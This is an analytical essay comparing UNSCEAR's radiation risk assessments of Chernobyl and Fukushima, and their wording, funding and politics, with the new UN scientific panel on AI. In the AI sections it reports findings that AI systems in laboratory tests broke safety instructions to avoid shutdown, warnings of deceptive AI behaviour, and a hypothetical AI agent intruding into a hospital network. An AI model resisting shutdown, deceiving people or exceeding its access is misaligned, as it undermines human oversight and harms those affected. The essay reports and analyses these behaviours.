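Projections of deaths from Chernobyl range from 4,000 to nearly a million, and much of the spread comes from counting different people. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed. A year later the World Health Organization added people in less contaminated districts of the three countries. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues covered the whole of Europe. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, two British scientists, covered the world in a report for Green politicians in the European Parliament. Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors published by far the highest projection, nearly a million deaths, in 2009.

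| Projection | Population | Deaths | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | About 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst areas | Up to 4,000 | Estimated doses and a risk model |
| World Health Organization, 2006 | The same, plus 6.8 million other residents of contaminated areas | About 9,000 | Estimated doses and a risk model |
| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | About 570 million people in Europe, up to 2065 | About 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) | Doses by country and risk models |
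| Fairlie and Sumner, 2006 | The world | 30,000 to 60,000 | Collective dose times a risk per sievert |
| Yablokov and colleagues, 2009 | The world, up to 2004 | 985,000, from all causes | Death rates in more and less contaminated areas |

The first four projections largely agree. The Forum's figure means that about 1 in 150 of the people it covers would die from the radiation, while Cardis's means about 1 in 36,000. Adding more people with smaller doses raises the total and lowers the average risk. It also makes the total depend more on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose, since the average European received less than a thousandth of a sievert. Yablokov reached his figure differently, by attributing differences in general death rates to radiation, although drinking, poverty and the collapse of health services also changed those rates.

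The Forum's press release, *Chernobyl: The True Scale of the Accident*, said that up to 4,000 people could eventually die. Many readers took this as the worldwide total, and some thought officials had already counted 4,000 deaths. The figure covered only the smallest population in the table. The choice had a scientific reason, since these people had received the highest doses and the projection for them was the least speculative, but that is a reason to state the population in the same sentence as the number.

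According to IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation*, the Forum also offered reassurance, calling Chernobyl a "low-dose event" and saying that most people in contaminated areas were highly unlikely to suffer ill effects from radiation. This statement and the figure of 4,000 could both be true, since the statement describes the risk to a typical resident and the figure is a total number of deaths.

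In its 2008 report, UNSCEAR counted the health effects that doctors had observed after the Chernobyl accident, including 28 deaths from radiation sickness in 1986 and more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, many of them due to the accident. It decided not to project deaths among the millions of people who received low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. It added that regulators could still use the linear model as a precaution.

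UNSCEAR's decision not to project total deaths from Chernobyl was defensible, but a reader who sees 28 deaths and no projection may conclude that the accident killed only a few dozen people. UNSCEAR could have published the range from zero to the highest credible projection and listed the assumptions behind each end. Governments with nuclear reactors would have disliked the upper end, and anti-nuclear campaigners would have disliked the zero.

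### Effects attributed and risks inferred

In 2007 the General Assembly had encouraged UNSCEAR to clarify when anyone can attribute illness to radiation. UNSCEAR's answer, which the Assembly welcomed in December 2012, separates two tasks. To attribute an effect is to look back at harm that has occurred and show that radiation caused it. To infer a risk is to use a model to estimate the chance of harm, usually before it could occur. The rules for attribution are roughly these:

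| Effect | Can anyone attribute it to radiation? |
|---|---|
| Burns or radiation sickness in one person, after about one gray or more | Yes, if the diagnosis rules out other causes |
| Cancer in one person | Not with certainty, though it can be plausible for a rare and sensitive type, such as some childhood thyroid cancers |
| More cancer in a population | Yes, if the increase is large enough to stand out from chance |
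| More illness in a population after doses like those from natural radiation | Not reliably |
| Inherited disease in humans | Not at present, though animal experiments show the effect |

(A gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and for gamma rays one gray is about one sievert.)

UNSCEAR recommended against multiplying very low doses by large numbers of people to estimate the number of victims. It made an exception for public health bodies, which may need such projections to decide where to spend money. It said these bodies should apply the method consistently, take full account of the uncertainties and treat the projected cases as notional.

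Critics of this rule can argue that if the risk of 5 percent per sievert is real, people should be allowed to count the deaths it implies, and if it isn't, safety standards shouldn't be based on it. UNSCEAR's defenders can fairly reply that a safety standard can deliberately err on the side of caution, just as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load, but a death toll should not err in either direction. Newspapers also tend to report a projection as if someone had counted the dead.

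The answer is incomplete, though. When a government is considering a plant that would expose a million people to 1 mSv, its advisers can infer about 50 cancer deaths and ask for better filters. If an accident later gives a million people the same dose, the advisers cannot say that it caused about 50 deaths. The biology is the same in both cases, and if radiation does cause those cancers, patients die of them whether or not anyone can prove the cause. UNSCEAR is right that nobody has observed such deaths, but readers also need to know how many there could be.

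### What "no discernible increase" means

UNSCEAR applied this distinction to Fukushima. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the committee's 2013 report stated that it expected cancer rates to remain stable and had found a theoretical increase in the risk of thyroid cancer among the most exposed children. It also expected no effect on birth defects and no discernible increase in cancer among workers. The 2020/2021 report, with several more years of data, broadly confirmed these findings.

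A "discernible" increase is one large enough to stand out from the chance variation that would hide 50 extra deaths among a million people. If a fifth of people die of cancer, chance typically moves the number of cancer deaths in a group of N people up or down by the square root of 0.16 × N. An increase of twice that size is just about noticeable, so the number of people a study needs depends on the dose:

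| Dose to each person | Added risk | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 1 in 200 | About 26,000 |
| 10 mSv | 1 in 2,000 | About 2.6 million |
| 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | About 260 million |

If the dose is ten times smaller, the study needs a hundred times as many people. Even a huge study may miss the effect, because small differences in smoking or diagnosis can exceed it. In the earlier example, 150,000 extra deaths among 3 billion people would be nearly seven times the chance variation, but nobody would find them because there would be no unexposed population for comparison.

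The body of the 2020/2021 report states openly that "no discernible increase" does not mean an absence of risk, as quoted in Hamaoka's *The novel terminology 'discernible' undiscerned Conclusions*. For girls exposed before birth or up to the age of five, UNSCEAR inferred about 16 to 50 thyroid cancers caused by radiation, depending on the model, but calculated that a study could not detect an excess of 50 or fewer.

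As a hypothetical example, if 500 girls in such a group would get thyroid cancer anyway, chance would typically move that number up or down by about 22. A standard statistical test would detect 16 extra cases about one time in ten, and 50 extra cases about six times in ten. UNSCEAR required a detection rate of 80 percent, which here would take about 63 extra cases. Readers can't infer any of these figures from the word "discernible."

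The meaning changed as other people repeated the finding:

| Where | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| The 2020/2021 report | 16 to 50 thyroid cancers can be inferred in the most sensitive group, too few to detect |
| UNSCEAR's press release, March 2021 | Future health effects are "unlikely to be discernible" |
| A commentary on the Japanese site Synodos | The exposure "will not affect the health of the inhabitants" |

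The UN Information Service's press release (2021) quoted UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, as saying that nobody had documented health effects among residents that could be directly attributed to radiation. This was accurate, but Hamaoka points out that neither the release nor UNSCEAR's 2022 briefings in Japan explained "discernible". A Japanese television station then reported that there had been no health effects from radiation. The commentary on Synodos uses both the careful and the careless wording within a sentence or two. At a meeting in Tokyo, Hamaoka asked whether UNSCEAR expected 16 to 50 cases that it could not identify. One of its experts didn't answer the question, replying that it was difficult to determine a significance level.

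### The thyroid screening dispute

The argument over wording took on practical importance when doctors found many thyroid cancers in Fukushima. In a first round of screening from 2011 to 2015, they used sensitive ultrasound equipment to examine more than 300,000 people aged 18 or under and found 116 actual or suspected cancers, according to Murphy in *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say*. By late 2022 the number had reached about 300.

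UNSCEAR attributed the excess cancers in Fukushima to screening. Japan's Ministry of the Environment explains UNSCEAR's reasoning in *UNSCEAR 2020/2021 Report (7/8)*. After Chernobyl, many of the cancers occurred in children who had been under five at the time of the accident, but UNSCEAR saw no excess in that age group in Fukushima. The Fukushima cancers also appeared within one to three years, while those after Chernobyl began to appear after four or five. A study in three other Japanese prefectures found cysts and nodules at rates as high as Fukushima's. The Ministry adds that doctors may have been finding tumours that would never have caused symptoms.

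Campaigners rejected this. Beyond Nuclear's *UN report claiming no connection between thyroid cancer and Fukushima disaster* (2021) objects that doctors had found 20 times the expected number of thyroid cancers. But the expected number comes from populations in which doctors mostly examine people who already have symptoms. If screening reveals many tumours that cause no symptoms, the ratio would be high even without any radiation.

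Hamaoka's objections are better. The first round of screening found no cancers among those exposed before the age of five, but later rounds found 16. The comparison with Chernobyl is also weak, because large-scale ultrasound screening began there only four or five years after the accident, so many cancers could not have been found earlier, and because the best-known Belarusian programme examined mainly the very young.

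Hamaoka reproduces supporting figures from that programme. Of the 18,267 children examined between 1991 and 1996, 82 percent had been five or younger at the time of the accident, as had 84 percent of the 37 with cancer. The youngest were therefore hardly more likely than the others to have cancer in this sample. But the overall rate was about 200 per 100,000, roughly five times the rate in Fukushima's first round, even though the Belarusian programme was also a screening programme.

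The study in the three prefectures is also inconclusive. It covered only about 4,400 children and found one cancer. At Fukushima's rate, the expected number was between one and two, so the result fits UNSCEAR's explanation but also several others.

Screening very probably explains most of the cases. Thyroid tumours usually grow slowly, so many of those that doctors found in the first two or three years must have existed before the accident. Radiation could still have caused a few dozen cases, as UNSCEAR's own models suggest. "Mostly the result of screening" would have been a safer conclusion than the statement Murphy quotes, that the increase "is not the result of radiation exposure".

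The choice of words affects patients. Hamaoka argues that more medical examinations are needed if the risk is too small to detect, but none are needed if there is no risk. However, more ultrasound examinations would also find more harmless tumours, and some young people would lose their thyroids to unnecessary surgery. Parents can weigh these dangers only if someone tells them that the likely number of radiation cancers is small but not zero.

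### Critics on both sides

The physicians' affiliates that alleged biased membership also criticized the content of the 2013 report. Rosen wrote that it drew mainly on the nuclear industry's data, left out or misread important exposures, and rested on questionable assumptions. The doctors feared that the industry would use the report to play down the harm. UNSCEAR's main reply was its 2020/2021 reassessment, which used more measurements and generally found lower thyroid doses. The reassessment is a better response to the charge that UNSCEAR had underestimated doses than to the complaint about wording.

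Belgian media reported in 2013 that members of Belgium's delegation to the committee had criticised a draft of the Fukushima report for playing down the consequences. If they did, readers can't tell how far the final report met their objections, because it includes no printed dissent like the Soviet one of 1958.

Hamaoka found a more specific problem with the 2020/2021 report. UNSCEAR concluded there that public exposures were too low to expect distinctive increases in solid cancers. Yet the calculation for girls exposed at age ten, in one of the report's technical attachments, reached the 80 percent detection rate at the average dose. UNSCEAR listed four reasons for caution about this result. Those reasons may be good, but UNSCEAR should have stated the exception beside the general conclusion.

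Other scientists accuse UNSCEAR of exaggerating the risk. Zbigniew Jaworowski, a Polish physician who chaired the committee in the early 1980s, argued for years that the linear model overstates the danger of low doses and frightens people for no reason. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine also doubted the model for low doses, because cells repair damaged DNA and the body eliminates many damaged cells. Exaggerating the risk can lead to deaths if it causes unnecessary evacuations. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, though some people would have had to leave under any estimate of the risk.

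Most expert bodies still prefer a straight-line model of the relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk. The National Academies' *Analysis of Cancer Risks in Populations Near Nuclear Facilities* (2012) notes that American and international committees have repeatedly reviewed and endorsed it. The data on atomic bomb survivors support it across the whole range of doses, though a curve fits better below two grays because risks between 0.3 and 0.7 gray were lower than the line predicts. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found more cancer at higher doses, even when the analysis was limited to doses below 100 milligrays. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 mSv, but it can't show what happens at 1 mSv.

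Both sides criticize UNSCEAR, but this doesn't prove that it is right, because a committee can take a position between its critics and still be far from the truth. UNSCEAR would give its critics less to argue about if it printed the projections from several models side by side, as the American committee did in 1980.

### The AI Panel's choice of words

The AI Panel has no unit like the sievert, so its conclusions depend more on wording. It promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is better than giving both sides equal space, which would mislead readers whenever the evidence favours one of them. But the panel doesn't explain how readers could tell when bias is undue.

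The executive summary often gives numbers for benefits but not for risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that over 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, that automated laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, and that AI may have cut the work of screening literature by about 60 percent in some settings. It gives no figures when it reports that fake sexual images circulate "more frequently" and that flattering chatbots have been linked to "several severe mental health incidents", including deaths. Readers who trust numbers may find the benefits better established, though the vivid harms may alarm others.

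The panel also doesn't give the deaths as a share of all conversations. It says that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. If each had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million did serious harm, there would be about 1,000 cases a week. A company could then truthfully advertise that 99.9999 percent of conversations do no serious harm, while a campaigner could cite 52,000 cases a year from the same data. The usage and harm rates in this example are invented. Nobody knows the real rate of harm, and the panel would have helped readers by saying so.

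The panel uses a lopsided comparison to show how fast AI has spread. It says that the Internet needed about 15 years to reach a billion users through the World Wide Web, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. ChatGPT's milestone is a tenth the size of the Web's, and its users already had the Internet. Conversational AI as a whole passed a billion weekly users within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. That is still impressive, at roughly four times as fast as the Web, but readers could easily conclude from the panel's figures that it was 90 times as fast.

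The panel warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. This is true, but it would be true whether agents disobeyed once in ten tasks or once in ten billion, and science offers no such guarantee about pilots or surgeons either. The phrase means that nobody can prove the agents are safe, but readers may take it to mean that disaster is likely. Readers make the opposite mistake with UNSCEAR's "no discernible increase", taking a lack of proof of harm to mean that there is none.

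The panel adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This makes the warning much stronger. But a minister would learn more from knowing how often this happened, and whether researchers had designed the situation to provoke it, than from knowing that a guarantee is missing. For example, an agent that disobeys in one of 50 ordinary office tasks poses a different problem from one that disobeys in one of 50 scenarios designed to provoke disobedience.

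Salvaggio, whose complaint about neutral wording came up earlier, traces how the people who build AI have disappeared from its official definitions:

| Definition | Do humans set the objectives? | Is the system "designed"? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes, "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| OECD, revised 2023 | Not stated; objectives are "explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated | Yes |
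| AI Panel, 2026 | The definition mentions no objectives | No |

The panel instead describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience. Salvaggio thinks this language makes software sound like a person. He thinks the definition also undermines a sensible point the panel makes much later in the report, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

The charge is partly fair. A definition need not assign blame, and the panel discusses developers at length elsewhere, including their control over safety testing, so it does not really hide them. But the choice of grammatical subject matters in sentences about harm. "AI systems violated their instructions" and "a company released a system that violates its instructions" can describe the same event, but only the second mentions the company a regulator would need to contact.

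### Rules that would expose a frame

No rule can produce a description without a frame, but a panel can make it easy for readers to notice the one it chose and try another. Each of these rules would have changed a sentence discussed above:

| Rule | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Give the individual risk and the total together, with the population and period | The Chernobyl Forum's 4,000 deaths |
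| Give the normal rate of the harm beside any increase or ratio | Beyond Nuclear's "20 times" |
| Show the result under each seriously held model, including one that gives zero | UNSCEAR's missing projection for Chernobyl |
| With any finding of no detectable effect, state the largest effect that the study would probably have missed | "No discernible increase" |
| With any finding of no guarantee, state how often failures occurred and in what kind of test | The AI Panel's warning about agents |
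| Name whoever made the decision that led to a harm | The AI Panel's definition |

Under the fourth rule, UNSCEAR's press release would have included a sentence like "Among the girls most at risk, radiation may cause up to about 50 thyroid cancers, too few for any study to detect reliably." This is about as short as the original, and a newspaper could hardly report it as "no health effects".

A panel with rival members could also ask two members with opposite leanings to each write a one-sentence summary of every main table before publication. If an American member wrote "five months of natural radiation" and a Russian member wrote "150,000 deaths", the panel would know that the table allowed both readings and could print the two sentences together. The AI Panel could ask a member who works for a technology company and one who studies harm to children. This would take an afternoon and make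 use of the members' different interests.

These rules have to cover press releases and summaries as well as the full report. UNSCEAR defined "discernible" carefully, but it did so in paragraph 213 of a long technical annex that few parents in Fukushima were likely to read.

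## Money, refusal and withdrawal

A government that dislikes a panel's work can cut funding for the people who draft its reports, vote against the panel, or stay away from it. UNSCEAR nearly stopped work in 2002 because it ran out of money. The AI Panel started with no budget of its own, and the leading AI power voted against appointing its members.

### How UNSCEAR ran short

UNSCEAR's money comes from the compulsory dues that states pay to the UN, but it reaches the committee through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The committee relies on outside consultants to review the scientific literature.

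According to Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002), the committee had $674,000 for the two years 2002 and 2003, about half of what it had received a decade earlier. The money for consultants' travel and fees had fallen much further:

| Two-year budget | Money for consultants |
|---|---|
| About ten years earlier | $180,000 |
| 2000–01 | $52,000 |
| 2002–03 | About $26,000 |

Norman Gentner, the committee's scientific secretary, told the magazine that the committee could no longer function. It cancelled its annual meeting in spring 2002 and planned to meet only once in the two years, in January 2003.

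Zbigniew Jaworowski, by then Poland's delegate, said that more than neglect was at work. In his view, the committee was being punished because it had "dared" to report in 2000 that Chernobyl had caused practically no observed harm from radiation among the exposed population. (His summary left out the roughly 1,800 thyroid cancers that the report described.)

### Punishment or neglect

Some people in the UN did have reason to resent the 2000 report. The UN's humanitarian office, which was raising money for the Chernobyl region, had published a booklet that year calling the accident a continuing catastrophe, and UNSCEAR's chair, Lars-Erik Holm, had complained about the booklet to Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The UN settled the 2002–03 budget after the report came out, so the timing of that last cut fits Jaworowski's allegation.

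The earlier cuts do not fit the idea that the committee was punished for its findings. Funding for consultants fell by $154,000 in total, and $128,000 of that had been cut by the 2000–01 budget, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1999, before the committee had finished its report. At most, the final $26,000 could have been cut as punishment.

Gentner's two more mundane explanations were that the UN was saving money everywhere and that the committee had no scientific secretary to speak for it in budget negotiations. General savings can't fully explain the cut, because UNSCEAR's share halved while the UN's regular budget stayed at about $2.5 billion for each two-year period. Someone must have given the committee a lower priority than most programmes. UNEP is the obvious candidate, since delegates and others described its relationship with the committee in terms ranging from "neutral"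 to "a divorce would help".

Jaworowski gave a milder account the next year in *UNSCEAR Back on the Job* (2003). He wrote that UNEP had been reducing the committee's funds for several years, and he did not repeat the claim about punishment. Neglect therefore probably explains most of the crisis, though resentment may have made the last cut easier. An official could easily blame a general shortage for a cut meant as punishment, so it helps to compare the panel's cut with those of similar bodies and to check when the cut began.

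Scientific journals publicised the crisis, and Brazil, whose Joyce Lipsztein chaired the committee, planned to raise it at the General Assembly. In late 2002 the Assembly urged UNEP to review and strengthen the committee's funding, and funding resumed. The committee met in January 2003, as planned, and reviewed ten draft documents. One was a new assessment of Chernobyl's health effects. Jaworowski expected it to appear in 2006, but it appeared only in 2011. The lost meeting may have contributed to the delay, though it can hardly explain all five years.

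The whole 2002–03 budget came to only about $16,000 a year for each of the 21 member states, and several of them could easily have covered the shortfall. Governments can readily rescue a committee this cheap, but they may also forget about it until its meetings stop.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly would probably have appointed the AI Panel's 40 members without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

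The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Her other main argument was about sovereignty. She said AI will help decide economic and strategic competition this century, and that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

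The United States could make a stronger case. It has three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, but its vote in the General Assembly counts the same as that of a country with none. The panel cannot regulate anyone, but its findings go to a meeting where governments discuss regulation. A definition or category of risk from a UN report could later appear in dozens of national laws that American companies have to obey. Outsiders also could not see why 40 candidates were chosen for the panel over more than 2,500 others.

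Other governments have given Washington some grounds for this worry. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, the G77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones, according to the United Nations transcript. Yoshua Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. An American official could reply that the pressure for recommendations will continue after Bengio leaves.

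The United Nations account of the February meeting also records support for the panel. Spain's delegate, speaking for Costa Rica as well, said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. The G77 regretted the vote and argued that developing countries need a fair part in shaping AI governance. Mexico praised the list's balance and regretted that the list as a whole was put to a vote. The European Union called on the members to protect the panel's independence, which it considered essential to the panel's legitimacy. Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

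The argument about mandate is the weakest of the American objections. In August 2025 the United States let the resolution that created the panel pass when it could have asked for a vote. Seventy years earlier, the United States had itself asked the General Assembly to collect information on the radiation from America's most important strategic technology. The sovereignty argument is half right. The panel has no authority over any country, but it may well influence laws outside the United States. The complaint about transparency is the strongest of the three and the easiest to meet. Britain's suggestion would address part of it, and the UN could address the rest by explaining how it chose among the candidates.

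### A wider American refusal

The United States has turned away from other scientific assessments too:

| Body | Earlier American position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Panel | Let the founding resolution pass in August 2025 | Voted against appointing the members |
| International AI Safety Report | Among the countries behind the January 2025 edition | Declined to back the February 2026 edition |
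| IPCC | Member since 1988 | President Trump ordered withdrawal in January |
| UNSCEAR | Founding member | Not among the 66 organisations that Trump ordered the government to leave in January |

The International AI Safety Report is the most revealing case because it does not belong to the UN. The UK government announced the 2025 edition as the work of 100 experts, with a mandate from more than 30 countries, including the United States and China. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had declined to back the next edition, which came out nine days before the vote on the AI Panel. The limits of the UN's mandate cannot explain that refusal. A general dislike of international assessments that might lead to regulation better fits both the refusal and the US vote.

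The United States has had little to do with the AI Panel since the vote. More than thirty delegations and groups of states spoke at the June briefing, but the United States did not. The American refusal is therefore broad, and it began before the panel had published anything. Changing the panel's wording would probably not end it, though a new president might.

### What China has done

In June, four months after China voted to appoint the panel, China's delegate backed a leading role for the UN in AI governance and praised the panel for producing a report so quickly. He said the world does not want an "AI Iron curtain" and asked the panel to give priority to helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. He also wanted it to encourage open-source AI.

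These requests suit China. Its companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and it gains influence when developing countries use them. China has also proposed its own international AI organisation, to be based in Shanghai, so it does not need the panel to gain a leading role.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the first report respectfully. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning about growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and Maria Ressa's view that the risks are too high, and did not dispute either. But these warnings apply to AI from every country, and most of the leading systems are American.

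So far, China has given up little by supporting the panel. Its support would mean more if Chinese companies gave the panel their records of safety failures, or if Beijing kept supporting the panel after a finding that embarrassed China in particular. Russia's support is also conditional. Its delegate told the June meeting that the report should be politically neutral and cover only non-military AI.

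### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The next round of talks was due in November.

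*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts side by side. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text calls it AI. The difference is harmless, but it suggests how hard the two governments might find it to write a joint scientific report.

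The dialogue shows that the United States does not object to discussing AI with an authoritarian government. China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). In two-party talks, nobody can outvote the United States, and nothing becomes public unless both sides want it to.

For some purposes, direct talks are better than any panel. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and Beijing suspects an attack by the US government. A message through the channel could explain the intrusion within hours. The AI Panel might cover it a year later, and only if someone had published a study of it. The governments can also discuss military matters, which the panel is not allowed to study. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that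 they agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications.

But the talks produce no assessment that anyone else can use. A health minister in Kenya who wants to know whether a diagnostic system is reliable will learn nothing from a private exchange between two other governments. If the two governments jointly announced that frontier models were safe, outsiders would have no data to check the claim against, and both governments would have an interest in making it.

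The talks therefore complement a panel but cannot replace it. The same was true in the Cold War. In the summer of 1958, experts from the nuclear powers and some of their allies met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret bomb tests, while UNSCEAR was completing its first report on fallout. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and both stayed on UNSCEAR. The AI Panel could help the new channel by proposing a public definition of a serious AI incident, which the two governments could adopt without endorsing the rest of the panel's work.

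### Who pays for the AI Panel

Under the resolution that created the panel, the Secretary-General is to support it "within existing resources". According to the transcript of the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African reporter quoted this clause to António Guterres in February and pointed out that the UN was running out of money. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funds. When another reporter asked why he was confident that the United States would pay its dues, he said it was a matter of obligation, not confidence.

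The United States is supposed to pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, and in early 2026 it owed more than $2 billion. Most of this debt had built up before the AI Panel existed, so it was not a punishment for the panel. It still affects the panel, much as general budget cuts in the early 2000s affected UNSCEAR.

On 30 June the General Assembly eased the shortage a little by changing a budget rule for a trial period. If the UN had a budget of $100 million, received only $80 million and spent $75 million, under the old rule it would owe its members the unspent $25 million, although it had only $5 million left. Under the new rule it would return only the $5 million. According to the United Nations, Guterres welcomed the change at the launch of the panel's report, but the change does not give the panel any money of its own.

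Donors have filled part of the gap. Tucker and colleagues list them as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to a philanthropic group founded by eBay's creator. Spain also offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, held in Madrid. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

Neither the United States nor China is on the donor list, so neither can be accused of buying the findings. But the panel has not published how much each donor gave, whether the support was cash or help in kind, or what conditions came with it. If one donor provides most of the money, it could halt the work by withdrawing. Tucker and colleagues say these gaps are not evidence of capture. They recommend a common fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

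Another weakness of relying on donors is that the General Assembly cannot tell Germany or a private foundation to renew a gift, whereas it could tell UNEP to find more money when UNSCEAR ran out. A modest guaranteed sum from the regular budget, enough for a few staff and two meetings a year, would protect the panel better than a larger sum that it has to ask for each year.

### Who runs the secretariat

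According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. They did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as the panel's secretariat and hoped to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI. He says these bodies compete for a shrinking pool of donations, fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own.

The office ended up in charge anyway. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO supply some of the staff. The resolution called only for support that drew on capabilities across the UN system, so this arrangement probably satisfies its wording, even if it isn't what the negotiators wanted.

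The United Nations calls the secretariat's role "enabling". That may be accurate, but the office also works on digital policy and would become more important if governments decided that AI needed more UN attention. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between the panel's science and the office. UNSCEAR suffered because UNEP took too little interest in it. The AI Panel could suffer because the office takes too much, and choosing its own chief of staff would help.

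### The donors' other investments

Ahmed alleged in the British newspaper Byline Times that there were ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. At least one such tie is on the public record. Bengio's non-profit research group, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had earlier given $30 million to OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Both donors are known for worrying about the dangers of AI, so a suspicious reader might expect their money to encourage alarm as easily as leniency. The tie does not show that either donor influenced the report.

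The UN's published answer is that members must disclose their interests. Ressa told governments in June that these disclosures are updated continually, and that members raise concerns about undue influence within the panel. This answer does not cover the panel's own donors. Ahmed's report is a good reason to ask for the members' declarations and the donors' agreements, but not yet a reason to reject the findings.

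### Belief in a country whose government refuses

Ressa said at the launch that the report avoids prescribing policy so that it is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Washington may still not use it. A government can weaken a panel at home by persuading people that the panel would raise the alarm whatever the evidence showed.

Suppose two Americans each think there is a 50 percent chance that a certain AI risk is serious. Both expect the panel to call it serious in 80 of 100 cases where it is. The first trusts the panel and expects a false alarm in 20 of 100 cases where it is not. The second has heard that the panel is a tool of hostile governments and expects a false alarm in 60. If the panel calls the risk serious, the first should raise her estimate to 80 percent, but the second only to about 57 percent. The accusation makes the panel's finding less persuasive without the government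 having to refute it.

This works less well on people who can check the evidence themselves, such as American scientists, many of whom wrote the studies that the panel cites. After the US government stopped taking part in the IPCC's work in 2025, American universities and scientific societies formed an alliance to nominate authors in the government's place. State legislators, courts and companies can also use a report that the White House ignores. The panel can therefore be credible in the United States, but much less easily among the federal officials who have the most power over frontier models.

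Those officials would take seriously a finding that embarrassed Beijing if the two Chinese members endorsed it, but they would probably dismiss a warning about the concentration of computing power in the United States, even one based on better data. The panel would do best with findings that American agencies can reproduce, such as results from testing open-weight models with published methods.

UNSCEAR had an easier start because both superpowers joined it. In 1955, a study gave the United States a way to answer calls for an end to bomb tests. It faced no comparable demand over AI in February 2026, so it gave up little by voting no. The superpowers could also dispute UNSCEAR's text without leaving the committee, as the Soviet Union did in 1958.

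A state that left UNSCEAR would withdraw its delegates and perhaps its laboratories' data. No seat on the AI Panel belongs to the United States, so the Panel's two American members can stay, but they can't provide their government's evidence.

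## Was UNSCEAR right, and did it change what states did

People who praise UNSCEAR tend to claim that governments trusted it, that its estimates were accurate, and that its reports helped end nuclear testing in the atmosphere. Each claim needs its own evidence, because governments can trust an inaccurate estimate, or accept an accurate one and keep testing.

The easiest claim to support is that governments trusted UNSCEAR. According to the United Nations record, when the General Assembly's First Committee debated UNSCEAR's first report in December 1958, the sponsors of a draft resolution commended the committee for its "valuable report" and asked it to continue. Soviet and American delegates drew opposite conclusions from the report, but both treated it as an authority. Most governments couldn't check the figures, so their trust isn't evidence that the figures were right.

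### How accurate the early estimates were

The United Nations working paper of July 1958, written by the secretariat and experts, is a good place to look for errors because it sets out its assumptions one by one and takes nearly all of them from the committee's main report. It lists sixteen steps in calculating the marrow dose from strontium-90. The calculation required assumptions about how fast the debris came down, where it landed, how much strontium passed through food into bone, and how much radiation reached the marrow from there.

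In such a long chain, honest errors partly cancel. If each of the sixteen steps is wrong by a factor of 1.2 and the errors are in random directions, the final estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If all the errors are in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of more than eighteen, although no single assumption looks outrageous. If the members had all wanted low numbers and let this influence them, most of the early errors should have made fallout look less harmful.

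The actual errors ran in both directions. The experts worked in rem, and 100 rem make one sievert:

| Quantity | 1958 assumption | Later value | Effect of the early error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time strontium-90 stays in the stratosphere | 10 years | About 1 year | Exaggerated the fallout still to come |
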